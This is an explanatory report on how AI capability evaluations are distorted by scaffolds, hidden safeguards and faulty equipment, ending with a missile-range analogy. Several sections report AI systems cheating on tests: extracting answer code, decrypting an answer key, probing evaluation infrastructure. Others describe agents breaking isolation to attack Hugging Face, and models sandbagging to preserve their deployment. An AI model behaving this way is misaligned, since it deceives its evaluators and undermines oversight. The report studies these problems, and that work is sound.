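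METR checked whether technical faults had lowered the new scaffolds' scores. It read the records of tasks on which they did much worse than METR's own, and found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs. It also searched all the runs for cheating with an automated scanner, then manually reviewed whatever the scanner flagged.

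To check whether the differences could be due to chance, METR used the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation on many new samples drawn from the existing results. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the estimate leaned towards METR's own scaffold, but neither difference was statistically significant. Earlier, less thorough trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had not shown major improvements either.

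The commercial products had no advantage, and the records suggest this is because their makers designed them for a user who checks in on the work. METR's tasks have no such user. GPT-5 under Codex often ended by offering to do more, although no user was present. In one run under Claude Code, Opus 4.5 followed a four-step plan to the end, identified its solution as poor and submitted it anyway.

METR says its adaptations of the two products were still rough, and it thinks small changes, such as a prompt telling agents not to give up early, could help moderately. GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model made for Codex, might have done better in Codex than GPT-5 did, though METR doubts it would more than double the time horizon. A larger token budget barely changed the result for Opus 4.5. METR's preliminary measurements also suggested that Opus 4.5 does better with ReAct and GPT-5 with Triframe,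 so METR probably compared each product with the better of its two default scaffolds for that model.

### Why the results differ

The quality of the first attempt explains much of the conflict. Meta's test allowed no tools and no reasoning, so almost any working scaffold would have been a large improvement. METR started with scaffolds that already let the model act, see the result and try again. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, found a similar pattern in published scores for software repair. Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of tasks with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, and 77.6% with OpenHands, a much fuller one. Anthropic reported a score of 80.9%.

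A decent first scaffold can fall well short of a better one. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* cites a result on SWE-Bench Pro in which Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% under the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code. METR found no significant advantage from using Claude Code with the same model. The results may differ because Anthropic built Claude Code for work like the repairs in SWE-Bench Pro, and because the standard scaffold was not METR's. METR could also have missed a modest gain.

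The kind of task also affects how consistently different scaffolds rank the same models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured this consistency on a scale where higher values mean closer agreement. It found 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results from code, and 0.15 on a set of web-browsing tasks, although the uncertainty around the lower figure was wide. The paper also found that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. Two scaffolds with the same average score may therefore reveal different dangerous abilities.

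*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested three scaffolds on five models, using general-assistant tasks that involve web browsing and reading files. Starace's preregistered prediction that newer models would depend less on their scaffolds failed on the harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.7, the most capable of three Anthropic models, scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with a scaffold that divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was only 6 points.

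The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 should be discounted somewhat. It excludes runs affected by a software error at the model's provider, and falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning mode to save money. ReAct had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool. Those two scaffolds organise the work differently, but in Starace's statistical model they gave Opus almost the same advantage over ReAct, so the tools may explain much of the gap.

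Sometimes the scaffold mainly changes how many tokens a model uses. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found this when it ran three recent open-weight models on 642 tasks with three scaffolds. Kimi K3 needed 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one scaffold and 2.6 million under another. Under a tight token cap, a difference like that could easily change the score.

Chance variation can also be mistaken for a scaffold effect when a test is small. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's average score on 15 customer-service tasks by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. The noise in a single run was 0.133, so the paper does not treat the spread as a formal test.

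These results suggest that a model's generation is a poor guide to how much a better scaffold would add. GPT-3.5 Turbo was too weak to benefit from Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo benefited greatly, and Opus 4.5 gained from Claude Code on one benchmark but not on METR's suite. The gain depends more on the quality of the first set-up and its fit to the task, which outsiders can't judge unless the testers describe what they did.

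### What testers should record

AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in July 2025, after its teams found that methods were often inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks. AISI describes it as a checklist meant to promote scientific rigour, shared knowledge within the institute and good craftsmanship.

Before the main experiment, testers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. The baseline lets them measure how much a new prompt or scaffold adds. They then find and fix glaring failures, make sure the model has suitable tools and try prompting techniques that might help. They report results in a common format, including techniques that failed, so that colleagues do not repeat them. AISI treats the parts of this work that rely more on intuition as norms that are still developing.

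The protocol also ties the amount of elicitation to the people who might misuse the model. Attackers differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A complicated multi-agent system may be a poor guide to what a novice could do, even if it fairly tests what a well-funded group could do.

*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the United States and the European Union, draws on AISI's protocol. It recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: two to five tasks for early experiments by hand, 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. The guide calls tuning on the tasks used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. A prompt tuned that way may fit the quirks of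 those tasks and make the model look more capable than it is.

For each round of changes, testers should record what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should also record which settings they tried and discarded, and why they chose the final configuration. The guide asks testers to report the reasoning effort, the provider that served the model, whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get around them. It is written for automatically graded tests and leaves the design of agent scaffolds to other documents, though it says many of its practices also apply to agents.

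Records of this kind would have done much to settle the RE-Bench dispute. Anthropic disclosed that its tasks and infrastructure differed from METR's, but readers also need to know which prompts and scaffolds Anthropic tried, and the score with each, to tell whether the model or the set-up limited the result.

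## Hidden filters, failed isolation and cheating

Testers can record only the conditions they know about. In several evaluations published in 2026, the real conditions differed from what the testers believed or intended. Filters and faulty equipment lowered some scores by preventing the model from showing its full ability. Cheating and leaked answers raised other scores because the model earned points without doing the task.

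### The safeguards on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a few trusted partners could use, but adds safeguards for general release. Most of these safeguards were visible to users. For example, when a filter detected a request about hacking or biology, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

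The safeguard for requests about building frontier language models did not notify users. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Anthropic's original description, since replaced. Fable 5 itself would still answer, but Anthropic would make it less effective by changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or fine-tuning a small part of it. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

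A safeguard that affected a tiny share of traffic could still affect a large share of one test. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could automate AI research will probably set it tasks like those the safeguard targeted. If the answers were poor, the evaluator could not tell whether Fable 5 had failed or Anthropic had weakened it. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page document, but nobody outside the company could see when it was applied.

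Researchers objected to the covert limit within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling it "appalling". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says the company imposed the restriction because it did not want to speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems with weaker safeguards. A second post by Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding it. Users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard could be narrower and catch few innocent requests, so Anthropic could release the model sooner.

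The day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Its revised system card describes a filter that passes such requests to an Opus model, or blocks them and gives a reason. The restriction itself stayed, and *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic also defended it on national security grounds. The article describes the original safeguard as a switch to a weaker model, which the original system card had expressly ruled out. This difference matters to testers because a switch can leave a record in the logs, while a quietly weakened answer does not.

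### Scoring a model behind visible filters

Even the visible filters made Fable 5 hard to score. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, reports that professional testers could not easily tell which model was answering. In Anthropic's own apps, including Claude Code, a flagged request went to Opus 4.8 automatically. Claude Code recorded the switch in a log, not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs. Most evaluators used the programming interface, where a flagged request produced a refusal. They could retry it on Opus 4.8 or count it as a failure.

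Vals AI, a company that tests models, published two scores for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which lowered its rank from second to 94th. The higher score measures the two models together. The 55.56% is at least a valid lower bound on Fable 5's own ability with those questions, because Fable 5 gave every answer that counted towards it.

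Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reports the two models' results separately instead. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The first figure excludes Opus 4.8's work, but the tasks it covers are unrepresentative because the filters had diverted science questions.

Such scores also go out of date when the developer adjusts a filter. Anthropic later revised Fable 5's biology safeguards, and a newer model, Opus 5, took over requests the company considers dual-use, such as those about virology. The same test could therefore give a different result even though Fable 5 itself had not changed.

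### Versions trained not to refuse

A model that refuses a task can get the same score as one that can't do it. To tell the two apart, developers test "helpful-only" versions, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 defines as models without safeguards and other harmlessness training. Anthropic tested several versions of Opus 4.6, with and without that training, and used the scores from any of them in its final capability assessment.

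Anthropic used an early helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for expert testing, for trials of how much the model helped people plan an attack, and for automated tests related to known biological weapons. Testing only the public version would have missed the risk from some of the attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic thinks a well-resourced state making a determined attempt could have a significant chance of reaching the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the model's weights, which would bypass the filters around Fable 5.

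The helpful-only version is still a substitute for the released model. Anthropic did not compare its performance directly with that of the final Mythos 5, though it expected the risky capabilities to be broadly similar. The version also sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on biology tasks. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions, partly because the model generally helped anyway. (Deliberate underperformance is a separate problem, which removing refusals does not solve.)

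Someone who can test only the public model learns much less. Vals AI got refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, which shows that the filters catch those questions but not whether Fable 5 could have answered them. An outsider trying to measure Fable 5's hacking ability would mostly measure Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledges this when it says that the two perform similarly on cyber tasks. But Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests such as writing software exploits.

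An outsider in this position cannot conclude that the underlying model is below a capability threshold, or check a developer's statement that it is. The test still fairly represents what an ordinary user would get on the day of the test. Some outside testers have better access. Anthropic gives external evaluators different versions of its models, some without harmlessness training, and OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one (METR, 2026). METR does not define the term, but it presumably means a version with fewer safeguards.

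### Faults in the testers' own equipment

Developers can also be wrong about conditions they control. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model has to make a small language model train faster. The speed-up depends partly on the processor, and Anthropic discovered that past runs had used several types of processor. In June 2026 it repeated the test on one type.

| Model | Published speed-up | Speed-up on fixed processor |
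|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 42.42× | 60.81× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.77× | 50.67× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.53× | 16.45× |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.99× | 3.95× |

Some published scores had been far too low and others about right, so the fault had also distorted comparisons between models. Anthropic treats a speed-up of more than 4× as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. The correction moved no model across the 4× threshold, although Opus 4 came close.

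AISI accidentally made one of its cyber tasks impossible by misconfiguring it, and a tester who had not noticed would have recorded an ordinary failure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how the model tried so persistently to get around the obstacle that it attempted to reach AISI's evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

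### Cheating that raises a score

AISI defines cheating as reaching the goal through a shortcut that the task does not or should not permit, whether or not the model intends to deceive. In its cyber tests, a model must find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. Some models searched the internet for solutions, attacked a system other than the target, or probed the testing software for the answer.

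Every model AISI checked sometimes tried to cheat, but more capable models did not do so more often. AISI found the attempts by having another language model read the records of each run. This monitor may miss some attempts, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

Asking the models about their cheating was unreliable. They described it as wrong less than half the time and often did not mention it in their written reasoning. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI therefore reviews records by hand for all its published capability evaluations. To the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated those results, though this does not rule out cheating that the reviewers missed.

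METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on these reviews. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the model's time horizon at a 50% success rate in three ways.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
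|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that were most informative about the horizon. Counting the runs as failures credits the model only with tasks it completed without cheating, but this may understate its capability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Cheating can therefore raise a score when testers miss it and lower the score when they catch it. METR considered none of the three figures robust, and instead judged from OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

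METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats. If so, two testers could get different horizons for the same model partly because one stated the rules more clearly.

Leaked answers had a much smaller effect on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that a model answers by searching the web. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an AI incident monitor, reports that the model recognised the test and obtained answers from the test's answer key. Recognising the test apparently helped the model score higher, whereas evaluators often worry that a model that knows it is being tested will score low on purpose.

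Anthropic corrected the scores in March 2026, after a better detection method found 11 "unintended solutions" in the multi-agent run. It blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The model still got eight of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The model could evidently answer most of these questions without the leaks, at least on a second try, so marking all 11 wrong would have slightly understated its ability. In its best single-agent run, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong without rerunning the questions.

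### Agents that were not isolated

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated with one another. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research.

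Scoring such a test usually assumes that each attempt is independent and that one agent produced each result. Neither assumption held for the agents in contact with each other. Wijk and colleagues think these agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar capability probably could not have reached, even in a long run. A pass by one of them would not show what it could do alone.

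### When a success is a lower bound

A success establishes a lower bound on a model's capability only if that model produced the result and did so by performing the task. A correct answer from Opus 4.8 does not show what Fable 5 can do, and an answer copied from a key does not show that a model can find the information by searching. Successes still count for more than failures, but the evaluator has to check both conditions first.

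A success that breaks the second condition is still evidence of some capability. A model that gets past a testing system's defences has shown an ability that, in a cyber evaluation, may be more worrying than the original task. The evaluator should report this as a separate finding, because adding it to the score would hide both the breach and whatever part of the task the model left undone.

An unchecked success distorts a result more when fewer tasks decide it. Eleven suspect answers among 1,266 questions moved the BrowseComp score by about a quarter of a percentage point. METR's time horizon depended heavily on a few long tasks, and changing how cheating was treated moved it from 11 hours to over 270. One false success could also matter a great deal to a judgement about a capability threshold if that judgement depends on a few of the hardest tasks.

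AISI warns that checking may become harder, because more capable models may find ways to cheat that reviewers and monitors miss.

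## Models that score low on purpose

Sandbagging makes a model look less capable than it is, which is the opposite effect of undetected cheating. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer et al., 2024) defines sandbagging as strategic underperformance during an evaluation. "Underperformance" means that the model shows meaningfully less capability than it has, and "strategic" means that either the developer or the AI system itself caused this deliberately.

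The definition therefore covers both a company that hides a model's abilities from a regulator and a model that holds back without being told to. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, compare the first case to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. In either case, an evaluator who trusts the score will underestimate the danger. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is hard to detect because it is a shortfall from the model's real capability, which the evaluator may not know.

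### Refusal, weak elicitation and test recognition

A model that refuses a task does so openly, so the evaluator knows the score reveals little about its ability. The difference between refusal and sandbagging is less clear when a developer trains a model to stop refusing. Taylor, Black and colleagues warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) that such training may remove only the explicit refusals and leave the model quietly underperforming. The model would appear to cooperate, and an evaluator would attribute its wrong answers about viruses, for example, to ignorance. If the model is holding back, this is closer to sandbagging than to refusal, even though nobody set out to mislead the evaluator.

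With weak elicitation, the model also has an ability it does not show, but it is not withholding that ability strategically. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models would have answered better after a different introduction. An evaluator could not distinguish this from sandbagging by the score alone.

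Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It does not imply a low score, and on BrowseComp it apparently helped a model score higher. The post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts models to take a shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. If the shortcut earned points, the model would score lower when it knew about the test because it cheated less, which is different from hiding a skill. The result comes from one task and a couple of days' work, and the post calls it very tentative.

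### Models with a known hidden ability

To check whether a method catches sandbagging, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they already know. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by "password-locking" them. They trained a strong model on good answers to prompts that contained a password, and on a much weaker model's answers to prompts that didn't. The trained model performed well only when the prompt contained the password.

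Researchers use the password to measure the model's full performance as a benchmark, then see how much of that performance an elicitation method recovers without it. For this to work, the password must unlock the skill without teaching it. Greenblatt and colleagues make the same distinction for prompts in general. Asking a model to act as a professional translator is a fair way to find out whether it knows French, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not.

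The experiments concentrated on fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples. On tasks with long written answers, such as coding and mathematics, a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter carries less information than a full solution. Fine-tuning on one kind of problem could also recover performance on others, including some locked with a different password.

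When many of the example answers were wrong, adding more examples did not bring performance up to the full level. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, still recovered most of the performance if the researchers could recognise a good answer and the model's first attempts were not too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore expect fine-tuning to be less reliable for abilities that exceed those of the people writing the examples. These may include the abilities an evaluator most wants to find.

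*The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 paper by Hofstätter and colleagues, used both ordinary password-locked models and models trained with circuit-breaking, which makes hidden abilities harder to recover than password-locking does. It compared prompting and fine-tuning with activation steering, which alters a model's internal activity while it answers.

On multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both kinds of model, but steering did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques also seemed to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible, because an evaluator who relied on prompts would have found the hidden knowledge but missed the hidden coding skill. However, many outside testers do not have the access that fine-tuning requires.

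### The UK institute's auditing game

In those experiments the researchers knew that each model was hiding something. A real evaluator has to work out which models are hiding something, without accusing honest ones. Taylor and colleagues describe a game that AISI ran with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI to test both tasks.

A "red team" prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one set of tasks. The three benign models had to score no more than five points below the models they came from. The red team also gave some models odd habits that did not affect their accuracy, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. A "blue team" had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models, then another 80 in which it could train them.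 The table shows the probability of sandbagging that the blue team gave each model.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team was right only about Oak. It flagged all three benign models and said it was confident that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it was right about Cedar and Maple but switched to the wrong answer on Oak. The team's stated probabilities of sandbagging are probably more extreme than its real opinions, because to win it had to give at least 90% to every sandbagger and at most 50% to every benign model.

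Yew shows how easily false alarms arise. It was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that the blue team already had for comparison and knew to be honest. The red team had added layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The blue team expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so ordinary mistakes, such as repeating a failed command, looked deliberate.

Prompting produced false alarms too. The blue team looked for prompts that raised a model's score by a surprising amount, but benign models often improved as much as sandbaggers did, sometimes after an apparently unrelated prompt. Automated tools for reading transcripts also flagged too much as suspicious. One listed Baobab's accuracy of almost exactly 50% as a possible sign that it was pretending to be average.

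Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better. Here they looked for signs of deception, and their scores were clearly higher for Cedar on many tasks. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the blue team did not trust them enough to act on the result. In a later overview, *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly across kinds of deception.

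The most useful method was to fine-tune a model on one correct solution to a task from the evaluation and see how much its score on that evaluation rose. This exposed Cedar. The blue team ran out of time to try the method on Oak's hacking tasks, but a later check found that it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 points. Oak's password raised its score by only 13 points, so the size of the gain from fine-tuning is a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

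Honest models sometimes gained as well. Baobab improved by 10 points on graduate-level science questions. At noughts and crosses, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and a model could repeat the winning moves from the example. Training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another also produced false alarms. After training on a single coding solution, the honest comparison model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning questions, as much as it gained from training on those questions. This approach also did not reveal Oak's hacking ability. Training models not to refuse, which had worked in *The Elicitation Game*, raised no scores here.

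Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it, and recommend that developers fine-tune the model on tasks like those in the evaluation. This suits an evaluator who needs to know what a model can do but not why it first scored low. However, open-ended work such as research may have no correct solution to train on.

The game covered only ten models, including five from a trial round, and one blue team, which is too few to estimate general error rates. The red team had also trained its sandbagging models directly, so they did not need to reason about when to underperform. A model that does reason about this might reveal it in its written reasoning, but might also resist fine-tuning better than a password-locked model does.

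### Adding noise to a model's weights

Tice and colleagues looked for a method that, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't need good examples for each task. They added random noise to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Noise normally makes a model worse. If a sandbagging model improves, the noise may have disrupted whatever was holding it back before damaging the skill.

They increased the noise in small steps, repeated this with five random patterns, and calculated an improvement ratio

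φ = m / b

where b is the model's score without noise and m is its best score with noise. A ratio of 2 means that some noisy copy scored twice as high as the original. The table gives some of their results for models with ordinary instructions and the same models with instructions to answer badly.

| Model | Test | Ordinary instructions | Told to answer badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | School science | 1.03 | 10.29 |
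| Mistral-7B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Llama-3-8B | School mathematics | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama-3-8B | Hazardous knowledge | 1.07 | 1.18 |

Two password-locked models also improved, with ratios of 3.12 and 5.00. A simple classifier using only the ratio distinguished sandbagging from ordinary performance with an average accuracy of 96% on models it had not seen. The gap can be narrow, as in the last two rows of the table, where Llama-3-8B reached 1.14 on mathematics when answering normally and only 1.18 on hazardous knowledge when sandbagging. Since m is the best of hundreds of noisy scores, even a model that is not sandbagging is likely to show some improvement by luck.

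AISI got much weaker results when it tried a version of the method after its auditing game. The average ratio was 1.09 on tasks where a model sandbagged and 1.04 where it performed well. Models often improved even after the researchers supplied the password, so the method could not separate sandbagging from weak elicitation. AISI's models were larger than most of those Tice and colleagues used, and some of its tasks were harder. Tice and colleagues had warned that the skills needed for harder tasks might be more fragile, and that noise could damage them along with the sandbagging.

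Another method, from clinical psychology, needs only the answers. Someone who knows nothing should score near chance on a multiple-choice test, so a score well below chance suggests that the person knows the right answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this on small language models told to underperform. Their scores did not fall below chance, but they favoured certain answer positions. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) followed this up by shuffling the options. A strong preference for one position may therefore be a better warning sign than a very low score, at least in small models told to do badly.

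### How often models recognise a test

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and reported a high rate of evaluation awareness in its audits of the model's behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this was linked to a specific choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 had a larger share of transcripts at that level than three earlier models.

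| Model | Transcripts scored 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The 43% excludes transcripts where the model only suspected a test. It also doesn't measure whether awareness of the test made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The post's main criticism is that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of this effect, so readers cannot tell how far to adjust their confidence in the audit. The post also calls Anthropic's wording confusing and its disclosure incomplete. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, had already listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than Anthropic believed.

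Developers may find it hard to train this awareness away. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model put this awareness into words more often as training went on. The same happened in a separate, small training run, even though the researchers had first removed the examples that mentioned being in a test.

The pattern extends beyond American models. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found several Chinese models recognising safety tests and changing their behaviour. Kimi K2.6 scored 60% on Neo Research's measure of evaluation awareness, but this is not comparable with Anthropic's 43%, which comes from a different method.

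### What this does to capability scores

Most of this evidence concerns conduct, such as whether a model cheats or complies with a harmful request. Anthropic's 43% comes from audits of behaviour, and the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating is also a change in conduct. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but neither figure shows how many points that model would lose on a test of hacking or biology.

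There is less direct evidence about scores. In one experiment, Tice and colleagues told Mistral Large to do its best on school mathematics problems. While opening files to find the test, the model came across a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It then solved 66.6% of 30 problems, while two noisy copies solved all of them. The original model wrote in its reasoning that it was answering wrongly because of the note, so anyone who read the transcripts could have caught it. The experiment shows that an incentive can lower a score even when the model isn't told to underperform, but not that recognising a test has the same effect without such an incentive.

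More recently, the testing organisation Apollo found that Meta's Muse Spark named Apollo and METR in its reasoning and deliberately underperformed to preserve its deployment, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. This is evidence that a commercial model will underperform in some test scenarios, but it does not show how far its scores would fall on an ordinary dangerous capability evaluation.

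Researchers can measure the effect by changing what a model believes about the test while keeping the task the same. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* does this by finding the internal activity linked to test awareness and turning it up or down. *Propensities Please* changes the prompt instead, giving a model a data-analysis question either on its own or with a note presenting it as part of a dangerous capability evaluation. The note warns that another correct answer will lead to the removal of some of the model's abilities. A lower score with the note would show that the model is holding back in response to it. If the model also suspects a test without the note, it may hold back both times, and the comparison will understate or miss the effect.

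## Missile range estimated from steep test flights

In July 2017 North Korea may have made its Hwasong-14 missile look more capable than it was, the opposite of sandbagging, by testing it with a payload much lighter than a nuclear warhead. The Hwasong-14 is an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a missile that can fly at least 5,500 km. Analysts agreed closely on how high and how far it flew in the test, but their estimates of its full range differed by thousands of kilometres.

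### Why North Korea fires missiles almost straight up

A long-range missile fired east from North Korea on an ordinary path passes over Japan. David Wright (2016), in *Analysis of North Korea’s Musudan Missile Test*, notes that an earlier overflight caused serious international tension. North Korea therefore usually "lofts" its missiles, firing them so steeply that they climb far into space and come down in the Sea of Japan. Lofting also lets North Korea observe the whole flight, according to Shephard Media's *North Korea launches first ICBM since 2017*. A missile travels farthest on a much flatter path, called a minimum-energy trajectory.

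Outsiders can learn a lofted flight's peak height, the distance it covered along the ground and how long it lasted. On 28 July 2017 the Hwasong-14 climbed to 3,725 km. North Korea said it covered 998 km in 47 minutes and 12 seconds, as Dewey reports in *North Korea conducts another successful missile test*. US intelligence put the distance at 993 km.

Nobody outside North Korea knew the weight of the Hwasong-14's test payload. A nuclear missile's payload is the warhead and the re-entry vehicle, a shell that protects the warhead from heat and force as it falls back through the atmosphere. A test can use a mock warhead of the same weight, a lighter one or none at all. A cover hid the re-entry vehicle during launch, and analysts had no access to the kind of flight data that some arms control treaties require states to share. The payload's weight was therefore a hidden test condition, like the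 filters that AI evaluators cannot see.

### Converting the observed flight into a range

A missile coasts after its engines stop, so analysts can calculate its speed at that point from the height and distance it reaches. Wright used this method to estimate the range of an earlier missile, the Musudan, after a lofted test in June 2016.

1. He built a computer model of the missile from estimates of its thrust, engine burn time, payload and other features.
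2. He adjusted the estimates until the model flew as the real missile had, reaching a height of 1,400 km and landing 400 km away.
3. He kept the same settings and calculated how far the model would fly on a minimum-energy trajectory.

The test implied that the Musudan had a range of about 3,000 km with the unknown payload it carried. An official US estimate had given it a range of 4,000 km with a 500 kg payload. Wright had long doubted that figure and expected about 3,500 km with 500 kg and 3,000 km with 750 kg, based on the performance of a related Soviet missile. The Musudan might therefore have been less powerful than US officials believed, or it might have carried a heavy payload in the test, and the flight's height and distance alone were not enough to tell which.

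In an analysis for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American science advocacy group, Wright calculated a maximum range of 10,400 km from the Hwasong-14 flight of 28 July. That figure excludes the Earth's rotation, which adds to the range of a missile fired eastward. With rotation included, Los Angeles, Denver and Chicago appeared to be well within range, New York and Boston perhaps just within it, and Washington perhaps just outside. Wright warned that the ranges would be shorter if the test payload was lighter than a real warhead.

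That warning was easy to overlook. The Diplomat (2017) quoted it in the text of an article but wrote in the headline that the missile could probably reach Washington with a nuclear weapon. The missile analyst Michael Elleman later observed in *North Korea’s Hwasong-14 ICBM*, published on the North Korea analysis website 38 North, that news reports and reference works had generally given a range of at least 10,400 km. Elleman still thought it reasonable to assume a realistic payload, because engineers would normally want to test the weapon they planned to use.

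### Reconstructing the missile

Other analysts used the missile's outside dimensions, its acceleration at lift-off and the known performance of the Soviet engines its own seemed to be derived from to estimate how it was built. They then simulated its flight with payloads of different weights. Elleman compared their results with Wright's.

| Analysts | Payload | Maximum range |
|---|---|---|
| Wright | Same as in the test (unknown) | 10,400 km |
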